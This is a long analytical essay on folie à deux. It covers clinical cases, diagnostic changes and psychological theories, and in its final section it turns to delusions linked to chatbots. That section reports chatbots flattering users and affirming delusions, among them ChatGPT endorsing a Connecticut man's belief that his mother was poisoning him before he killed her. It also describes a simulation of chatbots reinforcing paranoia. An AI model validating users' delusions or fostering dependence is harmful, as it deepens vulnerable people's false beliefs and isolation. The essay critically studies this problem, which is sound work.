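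The twins' history is also hard to explain by contact alone. The secondary was exposed to her sister's illness for 34 years before doctors diagnosed psychosis in her too, at 52, two years after their mother's death. She said the magic man had controlled her since childhood, which would mean her delusion began before her sister's diagnosis, though her account may be unreliable.

The case makes it plausible that the sister's company was sustaining the delusion. It is much weaker evidence that separation would have been enough without medication, and Shaikh and Lai do not report how either twin fared after leaving hospital.

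### The mother and daughter in Geneva

*Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* (Schopfer and Eshmawey, 2022) describes a mother and daughter whose recovery reversed the traditional pattern. The mother was in her early seventies, and the daughter, who had always lived with her, was in her early fifties. After the father died in 2008, they gradually withdrew from friends and relatives and came to believe that the people around them meant them harm. For ten years the mother did not leave the apartment, and the daughter went out only for necessities. An electrician who came to do repairs saw the squalor and called an ambulance.

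The daughter had severe malnutrition, anaemia and acute kidney failure, and needed intermediate care before she could move to a psychiatric ward. Her mother was obese. During their seclusion, the daughter had been giving her own food rations to her mother.

The doctors placed the mother and daughter on different wards and gave both antipsychotics and tranquillisers. Within a few weeks the mother no longer had delusions of persecution. The daughter became less attached to hers but did not fully recover, and she went home on an antipsychotic, an antidepressant and a benzodiazepine.

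Schopfer and Eshmawey identified the mother as the primary because she had authority over her daughter, steered her answers in joint interviews and had received her food. These signs of dominance don't show that the mother was deluded first. Schopfer and Eshmawey also state that her delusions came first, but neither woman had ever seen a psychiatrist, and hardly anyone else had seen them for a decade. If the daughter was the primary, the case fits the traditional account. Her visits to her mother's ward suggest that she may have been, because she reinforced her mother's delusions and the staff had to limit the visits strictly.

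The daughter's slower recovery has other possible explanations. Her doctors diagnosed major depression with severe psychotic symptoms, an illness that can produce delusions on its own, and she had also been starving. Schopfer and Eshmawey class the pair as *folie communiquée*, the subtype in which the secondary's delusion persists after contact with the primary ends, but that label describes the outcome without explaining why it happened.

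They conclude that separation was beneficial, and the effect of the visits partly supports this. But both women took medication, and the doctors never tried separation without it. The case is most useful as evidence that a supposed secondary can help keep a supposed primary deluded.

### What else changes on admission

A hospital admission usually brings medication, regular meals and sleep, staff who do not share the delusion, and other patients to talk to. It also takes people away from whatever they fear. *Folie a deux / induced delusional disorder* (Lourenço, Falcão and colleagues, 2023) describes a 56-year-old woman in Lisbon who believed that the neighbours had been persecuting her and her sister for five years. In hospital, a patient like her is away from the neighbours as well as her sister, so either absence could explain an improvement. This woman recovered only partly, while taking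 an antipsychotic.

Medication is the hardest of these changes to rule out, but one patient improved while his doctors were lowering his dose of risperidone. The patient, a 64-year-old retired professor treated by Lew-Starowicz, believed that a former colleague came at night, drugged him and had sex with him. He remembered none of it and believed it because his wife told him so. On the ward, he began at one point to doubt the story, but his wife came every day, and after each visit he was sure of it again.

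A lower dose can't easily explain growing doubt, so on this point the professor's case is better evidence than the twins'. The evidence is still limited, because he wavered only once and was hardly separated from his wife, who visited every day. Lew-Starowicz predicted that a longer separation would help him, but couldn't test this because the professor signed himself out after his wife announced a confidential business trip.

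*Folie á Deux Between Two Unrelated Individuals* (Jana, Praharaj and colleagues, 2009) describes a different patient, whose delusions persisted long after separation. The 37-year-old accounts officer had taken in a homeless woman in her seventies. He thought her behaviour abnormal and took her to a psychiatrist, who diagnosed schizophrenia. Yet he came to call her a goddess and to believe that his colleagues and the people of his home village were plotting against him. After a month in hospital, he still had the persecutory delusions. His doctors gradually raised his risperidone from 2 mg to 6 mg a day, and after another three weeks he agreed that the woman was ill and needed treatment. He seems to have responded to the drug, although by then he had also been away from her for seven weeks.

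To tell the two effects apart, doctors would have to separate the pair first and withhold medication for a fixed time, as the doctors in Kerala did for nearly a week with the son, who got worse. They would also need many pairs and a rater who didn't know which patient was the primary. Lourenço and colleagues call for prospective studies, which follow patients forward from diagnosis, because the best treatment is still unknown. Recruiting for such a study would be slow, and the study would be hard to justify for patients in danger, which may be why the literature is still mostly case reports.

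### The costs of separation, and what clinicians add to it

Separation can also be traumatic for the patients, according to an earlier report cited by Jana and colleagues. The New York twins had spent 62 years together and had already lost their mother, so even a short stay on different wards may have felt like another bereavement. A patient may also feel that giving up the delusion means rejecting the person who shares it.

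Separation can also leave a person without a carer. The Geneva mother had relied on her daughter for every errand for ten years. Bhutani and Huremovic considered the daughter's role as a carer when deciding not to send her mother to the emergency department for assessment. They could not have kept the daughter in hospital either, because she refused to stay and did not meet the criteria for detention. She went home with her mother, and was given a week's supply of a low-dose antipsychotic and an offer of outpatient care.

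StatPearls warns that separation may aggravate the condition, citing two papers. One, by Arnone and colleagues, reports no such harm. The other, *Folie à deux* by Talamo, Vento and colleagues (2011), concerns two chronically psychotic and highly interdependent sisters and a fatal outcome. That case is a good reason for care, but doctors can't estimate from a single case how often separation makes the condition worse.

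Most pairs eventually live together again. Shaikh and Lai warn that closeness alone can bring back the secondary's delusion, and they urge doctors to address living arrangements as well as prescribe drugs. In Geneva, the hospital discharged the mother and daughter on different dates, arranged a different psychiatrist for each and brought in social workers. The two were living together again when Schopfer and Eshmawey wrote their report, so any lasting benefit would have to come from the treatment and the new contacts rather than from distance.

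Mentjox and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that good long-term results also require psychological separation, meaning that each person learns to think and act independently of the other. Sharon describes an attempt to achieve this with one pair of twins. A male and a female therapist met the sisters together and encouraged each to express her own view of events, so that the other could hear it without having to adopt it. He calls this the most beneficial treatment so far, though one pair is weak evidence for that claim.

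Rebuilding outside contacts is the other common addition. In another case Sharon describes, a hospital gradually separated a mother and daughter who both believed that the father was trying to poison them. The daughter went back to school and spent time with friends her own age, while the mother took on work and social activities. After three months, each had feelings and reactions of her own. Both had also received electroshock, insulin and an early type of antipsychotic, so it is unclear how much the outside contacts helped. Rebuilding them is still sensible, because it gives a patient other people to rely on and can help even if isolation had little to do with the delusion.

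### The diagnosis and its withdrawal

The American manual renamed the diagnosis twice before dropping it. It was "shared paranoid disorder" in the third edition of 1980, "induced psychotic disorder" in the 1987 revision and "shared psychotic disorder" in the fourth edition of 1994. Lew-Starowicz sets out the last of these beside the criteria in ICD-10:

| | Shared psychotic disorder (DSM-IV) | Induced delusional disorder (ICD-10) |
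|---|---|---|
| The first person | Already has an established delusion | Has schizophrenia or a related psychotic disorder |
| The relationship | Close | Unusually close |
| Isolation | Not required | The pair are relatively isolated from others |
| The secondary's belief | Similar in content to the first person's | Taken from the first person, and not held before contact |
| The secondary's own health | No other psychotic disorder, psychotic mood disorder, substance or medical condition explains the delusion better | No earlier schizophrenia or related psychotic disorder |

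Neither set of criteria requires the secondary to recover on separation. But both exclude many secondaries who have a serious mental illness of their own, which helps preserve the old view of the secondary as a healthy person led astray.

The diagnostic criteria fit the two pairs from 2022 badly. The Geneva daughter had depression with psychotic symptoms, so she probably would not have met the DSM-IV criteria, though she would have met those in ICD-10. Shaikh and Lai describe the New York secondary's earlier diagnosis as unspecified psychosis in one place and schizophrenia in another. If it was schizophrenia, she does not meet the ICD-10 criteria.

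Clinicians had objected to these exclusions for years. Mentjox and colleagues found the 1987 criteria too strict and complained that they ignored how two people can influence each other back and forth. Arnone and colleagues also thought the criteria left out too many secondaries, and they found primaries whose illness was not schizophrenia or a closely related disorder, including six with depression or bipolar disorder. They proposed broadening the diagnosis rather than withdrawing it.

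The fifth edition, published in 2013, removed the separate diagnosis and classified each person by their own symptoms. A secondary who meets the criteria for delusional disorder receives that diagnosis, just as the primary would. Unbound Medicine's *Shared Delusional Disorder* notes that the label therefore no longer distinguishes the first believer from later ones. A secondary who doesn't meet the full criteria is diagnosed with "other specified schizophrenia spectrum and other psychotic disorder". The manual gives the example of a partner of someone with delusional disorder. According to *Shared Delusion* (2024), a case report on a parent and child, the condition also fits best in this category under the manual's later text revision.

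Doctors often can't tell who was deluded first or whether the secondary would have become ill anyway, and the change means they no longer have to. But the wording that Bhutani and Huremovic quote keeps the old assumption that the delusional material comes from "the dominant partner", although the evidence for dominance is poor. Read strictly, the example also excludes the New York twins, because their primary had schizophrenia rather than delusional disorder.

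The international classification made a similar change. ICD-10 gave induced delusional disorder its own code, F24, but ICD-11, in effect since 2022, includes it under delusional disorder, according to CISMeF's *Delusional disorder*, a French catalogue entry. That diagnosis requires delusions that last at least three months without a depressive or manic episode. A secondary who gave up the belief after a few weeks would not qualify, and the Geneva daughter probably would not either.

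Doctors still describe shared delusions. *Folie à deux: short literature overview and a case report* (2026) describes a Hungarian mother and son who refused solid food because of a shared delusion about their bodies, and it uses the old subtype of imposed psychosis. The German federal health portal still explains the ICD-10 code to patients in *ICD-Code F24*. However, the two current diagnostic manuals no longer treat a delusion that came from someone else as a separate illness.

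When applied to chatbots, folie à deux is therefore only a description of how some delusions develop. It is no longer a separate diagnosis and has no proven treatment, so advice to stop using a chatbot needs its own evidence. The old criteria would not have covered chatbot users anyway, because DSM-IV required another person with an established delusion, and ICD-10 required that person to have a psychotic disorder.

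## How one person comes to hold another's delusion: the competing explanations

In most explanations of folie à deux, the primary supplies the idea. The explanations differ on why the secondary accepts and keeps believing it, and so on what should happen when the two separate. If the secondary believes it out of habit, the belief should fade slowly, but it may persist if it protects the relationship.

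### Identification with a needed person

The oldest of these explanations, from psychoanalysis, is identification, in which one person unconsciously takes on another's characteristics. Oberndorf (1934), in *Folie à Deux*, proposed it as the main mechanism after analysing a married couple for two years. Both had been virtually confined to their home. The wife felt a whirling sensation whenever she went out, and the husband had the same sensation and feared slipping. Oberndorf thought living together and family predisposition mattered less.

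His case only weakly supports the idea. The couple had a neurosis rather than a delusion, and he traced their symptoms to identification with lost parents (the husband's mother and presumably the wife's father). Neither spouse had to identify with the other.

In 1938 the psychoanalyst Helene Deutsch applied identification to shared delusions. Her explanation, with what later analysts added, has four steps:

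1. The primary becomes psychotic and loses contact with the world. Freud had described delusions as an attempt to rebuild that lost world.
2. The secondary needs the primary and is in danger of losing them to the illness.
3. By identifying with the primary, or with the primary's delusions, the secondary keeps the bond.
4. The primary benefits too, by staying in touch with at least one other person.

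Suresh Kumar and colleagues quote Deutsch's view that the shared delusion is partly an attempt "to rescue the object", where "object" is the analysts' word for the person someone is attached to. She also thought the pair's closeness came from the same unconscious needs that later produced the delusion. If she was right, living together for decades is a sign of the attachment and does not itself cause the delusion.

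On this account, the delusion protects the secondary against losing the primary, so separation alone should not cure it and could even strengthen it. The delusion should fade only when the secondary needs the primary less. Some violent cases fit this account. The blog post *Folie à deux and homicide for holidays* (2018) summarises a review by Guivarch and colleagues of 17 articles on folie à deux and homicide, in which the killings came in response to a destabilisation of the pair. But doctors published these cases because somebody died, so they can't be used to estimate how often a destabilised pair stays peaceful.

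The secondary twin in New York is harder to explain this way. She improved by the second day apart, when her attachment can hardly have weakened. A defender of the theory could reply that she expected to be back with her sister soon. Later psychodynamic writers add that the secondary both depends on the primary and resents that dependence. This makes the theory even harder to test, because dependence could explain why a secondary keeps the delusion and resentment could explain why one drops it.

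### Learning from a dominant partner

Suresh Kumar and colleagues also describe an explanation from learning theory, in which the secondary learns abnormal behaviour from a more dominant and driven partner. Plausibly, the primary responds warmly to agreement and angrily to doubt, so the secondary goes along at first to keep the peace and gradually, through repetition, comes to believe the delusion. In 1956, Dewhurst and Todd compared the primary's influence to hypnosis. Researchers have since used hypnosis to produce delusion-like beliefs in the laboratory, but only briefly and in highly suggestible people.

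The eight-year-old boy in Kerala fits this explanation best. By copying his mother, a child could learn to repeat her story and point to the same supposed scars. Mother and son ran away from the hospital on their second day, so nobody found out what he would have said after a few weeks without her.

Learning explains what people say and do more easily than what they believe. The 20-year-old son in the other Kerala family had been bitten by a stray dog two months before his admission. He refused treatment so strongly that the neighbours, who he believed were trying to kill him, took him by force for an anti-rabies injection. He and his mother both got worse afterwards. If he had only been humouring his mother, he would have had good reason to accept the injection, so his refusal suggests that he believed the delusion himself.

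A learned belief should weaken gradually once nobody rewards it, and come back quickly when the pair reunite. The professor Lew-Starowicz described fits the second prediction, since his wife's visits restored his certainty each time. The New York twin improved too fast to have unlearned a decades-old habit, unless she had only been complying. The 20-year-old got worse during his week without medication, and his doctors admit they don't know whether separation would eventually have been enough.

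### Nobody else to ask

People often check an uncertain idea by finding out what others think, which psychologists call social comparison. StatPearls describes how a confused and frightened person with nobody else to consult may hear an explanation that matches what the primary feels. The two may eventually settle on it because agreeing is the only way to keep the relationship going. This explanation therefore also relies on attachment, which makes it less independent of Deutsch's than it looks.

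Isolation might also cause paranoia more directly. Suresh Kumar and colleagues argue that isolated people become mistrustful and feel threatened by a hostile world, which can end in paranoia. If so, two people shut in together could become suspicious at the same time, without either passing a delusion to the other.

If secondaries stay deluded because they have no one else to compare beliefs with, they should start to recover once they go back to work and friends, even if they still live with the primary, and should stay deluded if they leave the primary but remain isolated. Hospital admission removes the primary and supplies other people at the same time, so we can't tell from most published cases which change helped.

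Two cases count against the idea that company is enough to protect someone from a shared delusion. The professor was on a ward full of people who did not share his belief, but his wife's daily visits outweighed their influence. *Folie À Trois* describes a woman who shared a delusion with her sister and with another patient on a psychiatric unit, where plenty of people presumably disagreed. Her shared delusion with the other patient is also hard to explain on Deutsch's account if the two had met only on the unit. But the other patient was already ill enough to be in hospital and may have needed little persuading.

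### The two-factor theory

People reject many of the false things they hear from those they love, even when they have few others to ask, so an explanation of folie à deux has to account for the secondary's judgement. The two-factor theory, which Coltheart, Davies, Langdon and others developed to explain delusions in general, separates what suggests a false idea to someone (factor one) from what stops that person from rejecting it (factor two). *Measles, Magic and Misidentifications* (McKay, 2019) defends the theory and quotes a similar distinction from 1912, between interpreting data falsely and receiving false data to interpret.

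The usual example is the Capgras delusion, the belief that an impostor has replaced a loved one. Familiar faces normally produce a stronger automatic bodily response than strangers' faces, but *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* explains that people with this delusion don't show this difference. A man recognises every feature of his wife's face but doesn't have the usual response, which suggests that she is an impostor. He could also conclude that something is wrong with him, as his family will tell him. The theory therefore adds an impairment in evaluating beliefs to explain why he keeps the idea.

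In folie à deux the secondary often has no strange experience to explain. The professor had only his wife's word for his former colleague's visits. He got the idea by trusting her, which is normal and involved no illness of his own. It is harder to explain why he kept believing it. Sound judgement should have led him to reject so unlikely a story, but impaired judgement should not have recovered during a short time on a ward, where he began to doubt the story while his doctors were lowering his medication.

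Langdon (2013), in *Folie à deux and its Lessons for Two‐Factor Theorists*, re-examined published cases and argues that two-factor theorists have looked too much inside the patient for the source of the idea, when most secondaries get it from outside. She proposes that some secondaries acquire the belief through the ordinary social contagion by which people pick up opinions from each other. It counts as a delusion because it then persists abnormally, even if only until the pair separate. It may persist because the secondary has difficulty inhibiting a belief. Someone who believes the neighbours are poisoning the water has to set that belief aside for a moment to judge whether it is true. A person who cannot do this may take every odd taste as further proof.

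Langdon's proposal explains the delusion's persistence better than recovery from it, because a lasting difficulty with inhibition would remain after the primary had gone. Perhaps a secondary can set the belief aside only once she stops hearing it regularly. Researchers could test this by comparing recovered secondaries with people who lived just as closely with a deluded relative but never adopted the delusion.

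Another study applied the theory to five cases of folie à deux that ended in homicide. In each, the primary appeared to be the source of the delusion, and every patient showed some impairment in evaluating beliefs, though the causes varied. Some secondaries held the belief only briefly, which suggested that they had a motive for believing it rather than brain damage. In most cases, isolation had made it harder to assess the belief critically. This matters in court because a secondary who gives up the belief soon after separation may not have been deluded in the full sense at the time of the killing.

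Five retrospective cases can't establish this, because anyone who knows that a person killed over a false belief will probably find fault with that person's judgement. The more useful result is that a motive can have the same effect as an impairment. Deutsch's secondary needs the primary too much to disagree, and that need then counts as one kind of factor two. Lack of other company counts as another.

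After separation, a secondary whose judgement is impaired by illness should stay deluded, while one with a motive for sharing the delusion should recover when the motive goes. The accounts officer who still had persecutory delusions after a month in hospital looks like the first kind, and the New York twin looks like the second. But both classifications are based on the outcome they are supposed to predict. A fair test would assess the secondary's judgement on other matters before the separation.

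### Belief as a way of belonging

In *Derationalizing Delusions*, Bell, Raihani and Wilkinson (2020) doubt that impaired reasoning explains much about delusions, even in the person who first develops them. Most people with delusions reason normally about everything else. In the beads task, a common test of hasty judgement, people draw beads until they feel ready to say which of two jars the beads come from. In pooled studies, patients with delusions drew only 0.6 fewer beads than patients without them, and 40% to 50% showed no sign of haste.

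Healthy people can also acquire very strange beliefs from each other. Bell and colleagues cite towns where residents feared a "phantom anaesthetist" who gassed people, and a religious group whose members expected God to appear on a particular cable channel. Accepting such a belief may be sensible in one respect, because a person who rejects it could lose the support of everyone around them.

They count some cases of folie à deux as further evidence. In one, a person took over the delusion of a primary with dementia, that neighbours kept burgling the house and putting the things back. In another, parents came to believe their son, who had a psychosis caused by amphetamines, when he said that persecutors had bugged his walls and that he could pick out the bricks with listening devices by their look. Bell and colleagues say that these secondaries did not share the relevant risk factors. For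 the parents this is fairly convincing, since the son's illness came from a drug and is poor evidence of anything hereditary. (They also write that being related is essential to the disorder, which can't be right, because married couples are among the commonest pairs.)

Bell and colleagues' own theory is that delusions involve a fault in coalitional cognition, the mental processes by which people form alliances, judge status and manage their place in a group. The fault stops a deluded person's beliefs from adjusting to the company they keep, as beliefs normally do. A healthy secondary has no such fault, so her belief is an ordinary adjustment to a very small group and should change when the group does. This theory predicts quick recovery most clearly, and the New York twin fits that prediction well, although her earlier diagnosis of psychosis makes her a poor example of a healthy secondary.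 The son in Kerala and the accounts officer don't fit, unless they were ill in the way primaries are. Bell and colleagues accept that many secondaries may have risk factors of their own, so their explanation covers only some pairs.

Other social accounts focus on whom people believe. Miyazono and Salice argue that two problems with testimony contribute to delusions in schizophrenia. *Social approaches to delusions* (2021) summarises these problems as losing contact with what others say and giving it too little weight. *The Social Roots of Delusions* (Williams, Wilkinson and Miyazono, 2026) similarly argues that isolation and mistrust sustain clinical delusions by cutting people off from correction.

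Separation should relieve isolation more readily than mistrust. Admission ends isolation at once, since nurses and other patients are there to talk to, but a secondary who thinks the nurses are part of the plot will discount what they say. That may be why some secondaries improve in a day and others need months, although nobody seems to have measured mistrust in the two groups.

Corlett and colleagues do not accept that delusions need a specifically social explanation. They attribute paranoia to changes in how people respond to uncertainty of any kind. Razavi, Moutoussis and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-approaches lead to pseudo-explanations*, reply that such general processes matter but are not the whole cause. The dispute is mainly about how paranoia arises in someone who is ill. Even if Corlett and colleagues are right about that, a healthy relative could still adopt the paranoid belief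 through ordinary trust.

### What the secondary adds

*Folie à deux and homicide for holidays* reproduces a description in which the secondary helps shape the delusion, a larger part than the explanations so far have mostly given them. The secondary resists at first and yields little by little, but also gets the primary to correct and modify the delusion, until both repeat the same version in almost the same words. Arnone and colleagues list a historical definition in which healthy people similarly "elaborate on the induced delusions".

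If secondaries often repair the weak points in a story, copying can't be the whole explanation, because they are also reasoning in the story's favour. That is easier to understand if they have a motive for keeping the belief, or if people reason mainly to persuade and coordinate with each other, as some researchers cited by Bell and colleagues argue.

Direct evidence is scarce, partly because doctors usually meet a pair after the shared delusion has fully formed. They would need dated statements from both people to show who added what, and couples and sisters who live together rarely leave such records.

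In *Analysis of Delusional Statements from 15 Japanese Cases of ‘Folie à Deux’*, Shimizu, Kubota and colleagues (2006) tracked the pronouns patients used over the course of the illness. They studied their own case of a married couple and 14 cases from the Japanese literature. Patients with paranoid schizophrenia, paranoid disorder or shared psychotic disorder typically said, in effect, "we are persecuted", while those with nonparanoid schizophrenia mostly said "I am persecuted". Shimizu and colleagues suggest that the two forms may reflect two different ways that delusions become linked.

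A secondary who says "we" has joined a common cause, as Deutsch and Bell would both expect, while two people who each say "I" may have separate illnesses with similar content. But a secondary can say "we" while repeating the primary word for word, so the pronoun doesn't show that the secondary added anything to the delusion. Japanese speakers also often leave out the subject of a sentence, and the reporting doctors may have supplied some of the pronouns. If the distinction is real, patients who say "we" should recover more often after separation, which would be easy to check in new cases.

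### What the partner has to supply

The explanations make quite different demands on the person who shares the belief.

| Explanation | What the partner must supply | What the partner can lack |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | An emotional hold, so that the secondary fears losing them | Authority |
| Learning | Authority, or control of something the secondary wants | Sincere belief |
| Loss of social comparison | Steady agreement, while nobody else is there to disagree | Authority and any special knowledge |
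| Two-factor theory | An idea, and enough credibility for it to be taken seriously | An emotional hold, if the secondary's judgement is already impaired |
| Social accounts | Standing as an ally or a trusted informant | Sincere belief, if the secondary thinks it sincere |

Although the delusion is called "shared", most of these explanations do not require the primary to believe it sincerely. A partner who only pretended to believe could have the same effect, provided that the secondary did not notice. Deutsch's account comes closest to requiring sincere belief, because the secondary identifies with someone who really is deluded.

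Independence also determines whether the secondary has any good reason to believe. Suppose the odds that a neighbour is poisoning the well are 1 to 1,000, and a witness is 50 times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report shortens the odds to 1 to 20. A second, equally reliable witness who has seen the evidence separately brings them to 5 to 2 in favour. If the second witness is only repeating the first, the odds stay at 1 to 20, however often the two discuss it. A daughter who adopts her mother's suspicion and then agrees with her adds no new evidence, though to the mother it may feel like a second witness.

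All of these explanations require at least steady agreement, which by itself can explain only why a belief lasts. The idea must come from another source, which may well be the believer.

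## 2023 to 2025: how the comparison with chatbots was made and disputed

An early warning about chatbots and delusions came in a 2023 editorial by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark. He suggested that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, but his argument did not depend on chatbots agreeing with users. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) gives two of his reasons, that the conversations feel realistic and that the technology is complex enough to leave room for paranoid explanations. The news site PsyPost reports a third, that talking to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine creates a mental conflict that could set off psychosis in a predisposed person.

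A chatbot that constantly contradicted its users would be just as lifelike and hard to understand. Agreement became central to the discussion only in 2025.

### From a hypothesis to a collection of cases

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because its replies were too flattering and agreeable. The episode made sycophancy a public issue and showed that an ordinary update could make it much worse. But the update was available too briefly to explain the cases that newspapers reported that summer. Augustin and colleagues cite one of these cases, in which a 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness had spent more than 300 hours talking to a chatbot.

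In the most serious case, in August, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology executive in Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself. ChatGPT had repeatedly affirmed his belief that she was poisoning him, according to *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026). Augustin and colleagues quote press accounts of one exchange, in which ChatGPT called his mother's anger at him for switching off a printer they shared "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset".

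In most human cases of folie à deux, the person at home shares the delusion, and the supposed enemies are neighbours or colleagues. The Soelberg case differs in this respect. His mother, who lived with him and might have corrected his belief, became the supposed enemy, while the chatbot agreed with him.

Østergaard wrote a follow-up in July 2025, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions*, with the subtitle "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases". At about the same time, Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues were collecting press reports. They had 17 cases in their 2025 preprint and 20 in the version that appeared in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2026, *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*. They found three recurring themes:

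- a spiritual awakening, or the discovery of a hidden truth about reality
- a belief that the chatbot is conscious or divine
- a romance or other attachment that the user believes the chatbot returns

Many of the users had started with everyday tasks and came to hold these beliefs over time. Morrin and colleagues call this "epistemic drift", a gradual loss of confidence in what other people accept as real.

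In two of the three themes, the delusion is about the chatbot itself. That is unusual in folie à deux, where the pair mostly share a belief about the outside world. One exception is the accounts officer who took in a homeless woman and came to call her a goddess. A delusion about the partner can also make the partner's other claims more believable, because a user who thinks the chatbot is divine has more reason to trust its replies.

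The collection can't show how common such cases are or what caused them. Journalists choose dramatic stories, and *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), which tests how chatbots respond to simulated delusions, cautions that nobody had clinically validated the 17 cases. The diagnoses are also uncertain. Morrin told Scientific American in *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that the 17 cases showed none of the hallucinations or disordered thought he would expect in schizophrenia. Nielsen and Osler, however, think the later collection suggests a mixture of illnesses, including schizophrenia. Neither Morrin nor his critics can settle this from newspaper reports alone, because they would need to examine the patients.

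### The loop

Dohnány and colleagues published the first version of "Technological folie à deux" in July 2025 and a revised version in *Nature Mental Health* in March 2026. Two of the researchers, Matthew Nour and Alastair Reid, had seen similar cases among patients with emerging psychosis and mania in British clinics. The team argues that the danger comes from the user's biases and the chatbot's faults reinforcing each other, not from either alone, and calls this bidirectional belief amplification.

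Their simulated conversations, described below, all begin with a user whose colleagues went to lunch without him. The same example can show how the loop is supposed to work:

1. The man asks whether his colleagues are excluding him. *Confirmation bias*, the tendency to give more weight to information that fits what one already believes, makes the missed lunch stand out more than the lunches he attended.
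2. The reply takes his suspicion seriously and adds to it. This is partly *sycophancy* and partly *role play*, the model's capacity to adapt its manner to the conversation so far. A worried user may get a loyal confidant.
3. He takes the reply as confirmation from outside. *Anthropomorphism*, the tendency to see human qualities in things that lack them, makes it feel like the judgement of a friend, and its fluency makes it sound well informed. *Motivated reasoning*, which leads people towards conclusions they find comforting, discourages him from looking for flaws.
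4. He writes back with more conviction. His message joins the text from which the model produces its next reply, and the loop starts again.

A second loop involves the man's relationship with the chatbot. People prefer the company of those who agree with them, and chatbots' replies often encourage attachment or keep the conversation going. As he grows closer to the chatbot, he may spend less time with colleagues who could tell him the lunch was arranged at the last minute.

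Some steps have better support than others. Motivated reasoning doesn't obviously explain why someone would believe in a plot against him, although a plot may be easier to bear than being disliked. The evidence on anthropomorphism is also thin, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a study of general knowledge questions in which people's beliefs shifted more if they thought the chatbot was intelligent, while thinking it was conscious mattered less. If that result extends to delusions, a user could enter the loop without believing the chatbot is conscious.

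Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be more dangerous for people with psychosis, partly because such people tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Results from the beads task suggest that this tendency is weak. Dohnány and colleagues also suggest, more convincingly, that socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot because it cannot reject them, and so miss the ordinary conversations in which others would question their ideas.

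### The simulation

To test whether the loop could occur, Dohnány and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play both sides of 300 conversations. One copy played a user, with instructions that set how paranoid the user was at the start. Another played the chatbot in one of six personas, which ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. The researchers ran each pairing of user and persona ten times, with ten turns per conversation. A third copy then rated every message for paranoia on a scale from 1 to 10.

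They used regression to test whether paranoia in one speaker's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message, controlling for the pairing, the stage of the conversation and the speaker's own previous level of paranoia.

| Earlier message | Later message | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | User | 0.374 |
| User | Chatbot | 0.450 |

If we read the coefficients as points on the rating scale, the first means that when a chatbot message scored one point higher, the user's next message scored about 0.37 points higher on average, other things being equal. The second means that when a user message scored one point higher, the chatbot's reply scored 0.45 points higher. Both results were highly statistically significant. Influence therefore seemed to run in both directions, slightly more strongly from user to chatbot.

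However, mutual influence does not necessarily produce a spiral. If the paranoia in a user's message rises by one point, the paranoia in the chatbot's reply rises by 0.45, which in turn raises the paranoia in the user's next message by 0.45 × 0.374, or about 0.17. Since this is less than a fifth of the original rise, the effect of this feedback alone would soon fade.

Paranoia keeps growing only if the speakers also hold on to much of their own earlier paranoia. Call the share that each carries over from one turn to the next *a*, and assume for simplicity that it is the same for both. A disturbance then grows when

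(1 − *a*)² < 0.374 × 0.450,

which means when *a* is above about 0.59. Below that level the disturbance dies away. The two published coefficients can't tell us which side of the line the conversations were on. Dohnány and colleagues also measured the change in paranoia from the first message to the last, and they print an example in which it builds up, but the coefficients by themselves don't establish that conversations generally escalate.

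The larger problem is that no people took part. The simulated user was a language model, and language models adapt readily to the text they are given. The 0.374 figure may therefore measure how easily one instance of GPT-4o-mini goes along with another. A real user might be more stubborn, or might stop chatting and check the belief with a colleague. Someone who is lonely and has not slept might also be more easily swayed.

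The personas create a different difficulty. Dohnány and colleagues chose them to imitate how a chatbot might plausibly behave after a long exchange. But a chatbot instructed to reinforce paranoia will do so, and its replies count towards the average. The simulation can suggest what happens once a chatbot behaves this way, but not how often an ordinary chatbot starts to do so without instructions.

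Using the same model as judge adds some uncertainty because it might mistake a shared style for shared paranoia. A ten-turn exchange about one missed lunch is also far shorter than 300 hours. The very low p-values do not address these limitations, since running more simulations can make them smaller.

Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They describe the simulation as a proof of concept that reveals little about human thinking, and call many parts of their proposal speculative. The revised version is slightly more cautious than the preprint on some points. For example, it describes chatbot replies as "often" fluent and confident whatever their accuracy, where the preprint used "invariably". The simulation makes the hypothesis precise enough to test, but the human side of the feedback loop still needs evidence from people.

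### Sharing a relationship instead of a belief

Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, accept the feedback loop but want to explain why people enter it and stay. They assume that chatbots have no beliefs or experiences. On that assumption, a user and a chatbot can't share a delusion, but they do share the form of a relationship. The user supplies the belief, the interpretation and the feeling, and the chatbot gives replies that fit, so the exchange looks like one between two people who understand each other.

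Brosnahan and Lipińska see a conflict between the appearance of a partner and the absence of one, which they call "ontological dissonance". It resembles the conflict Østergaard described in 2023. Most people deal with it by treating the chatbot as a tool. An isolated or grieving user may find that harder, because leaving feels like ending a relationship, while staying means ignoring what he knows about the chatbot. They call this a double bind, a term from family research for a situation where incompatible demands leave a person no acceptable response.

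One way out is to decide that the partner is real but restrained. In an exchange they give as typical, a chatbot says that it does not understand the user and that it follows guidelines. The user concludes that somebody is restricting what it can say, and so takes the disclaimer, which should have weakened the belief, as evidence for it. This plausibly explains why disclaimers can fail, which the simpler version of the loop does not.

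Brosnahan and Lipińska think users experience a chatbot's resistance as a matter of procedure, which does not threaten the relationship or the belief, because the chatbot loses nothing by disagreeing. It can refuse a request or correct a mistake and will still answer the next message as usual. When a wife doubts her husband's story, by contrast, she risks a quarrel, and he risks losing her support.

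A chatbot's having nothing at stake can partly explain why users dismiss its disagreement, but it can't be the whole explanation. A witness with nothing at stake is usually more credible than one who stands to gain or lose, and people accept corrections from dictionaries. A chatbot also has nothing at stake when it agrees. If users dismiss its disagreement but value its agreement, the difference must come from what they want to hear, which is the motivated reasoning already in Dohnány and colleagues' account.

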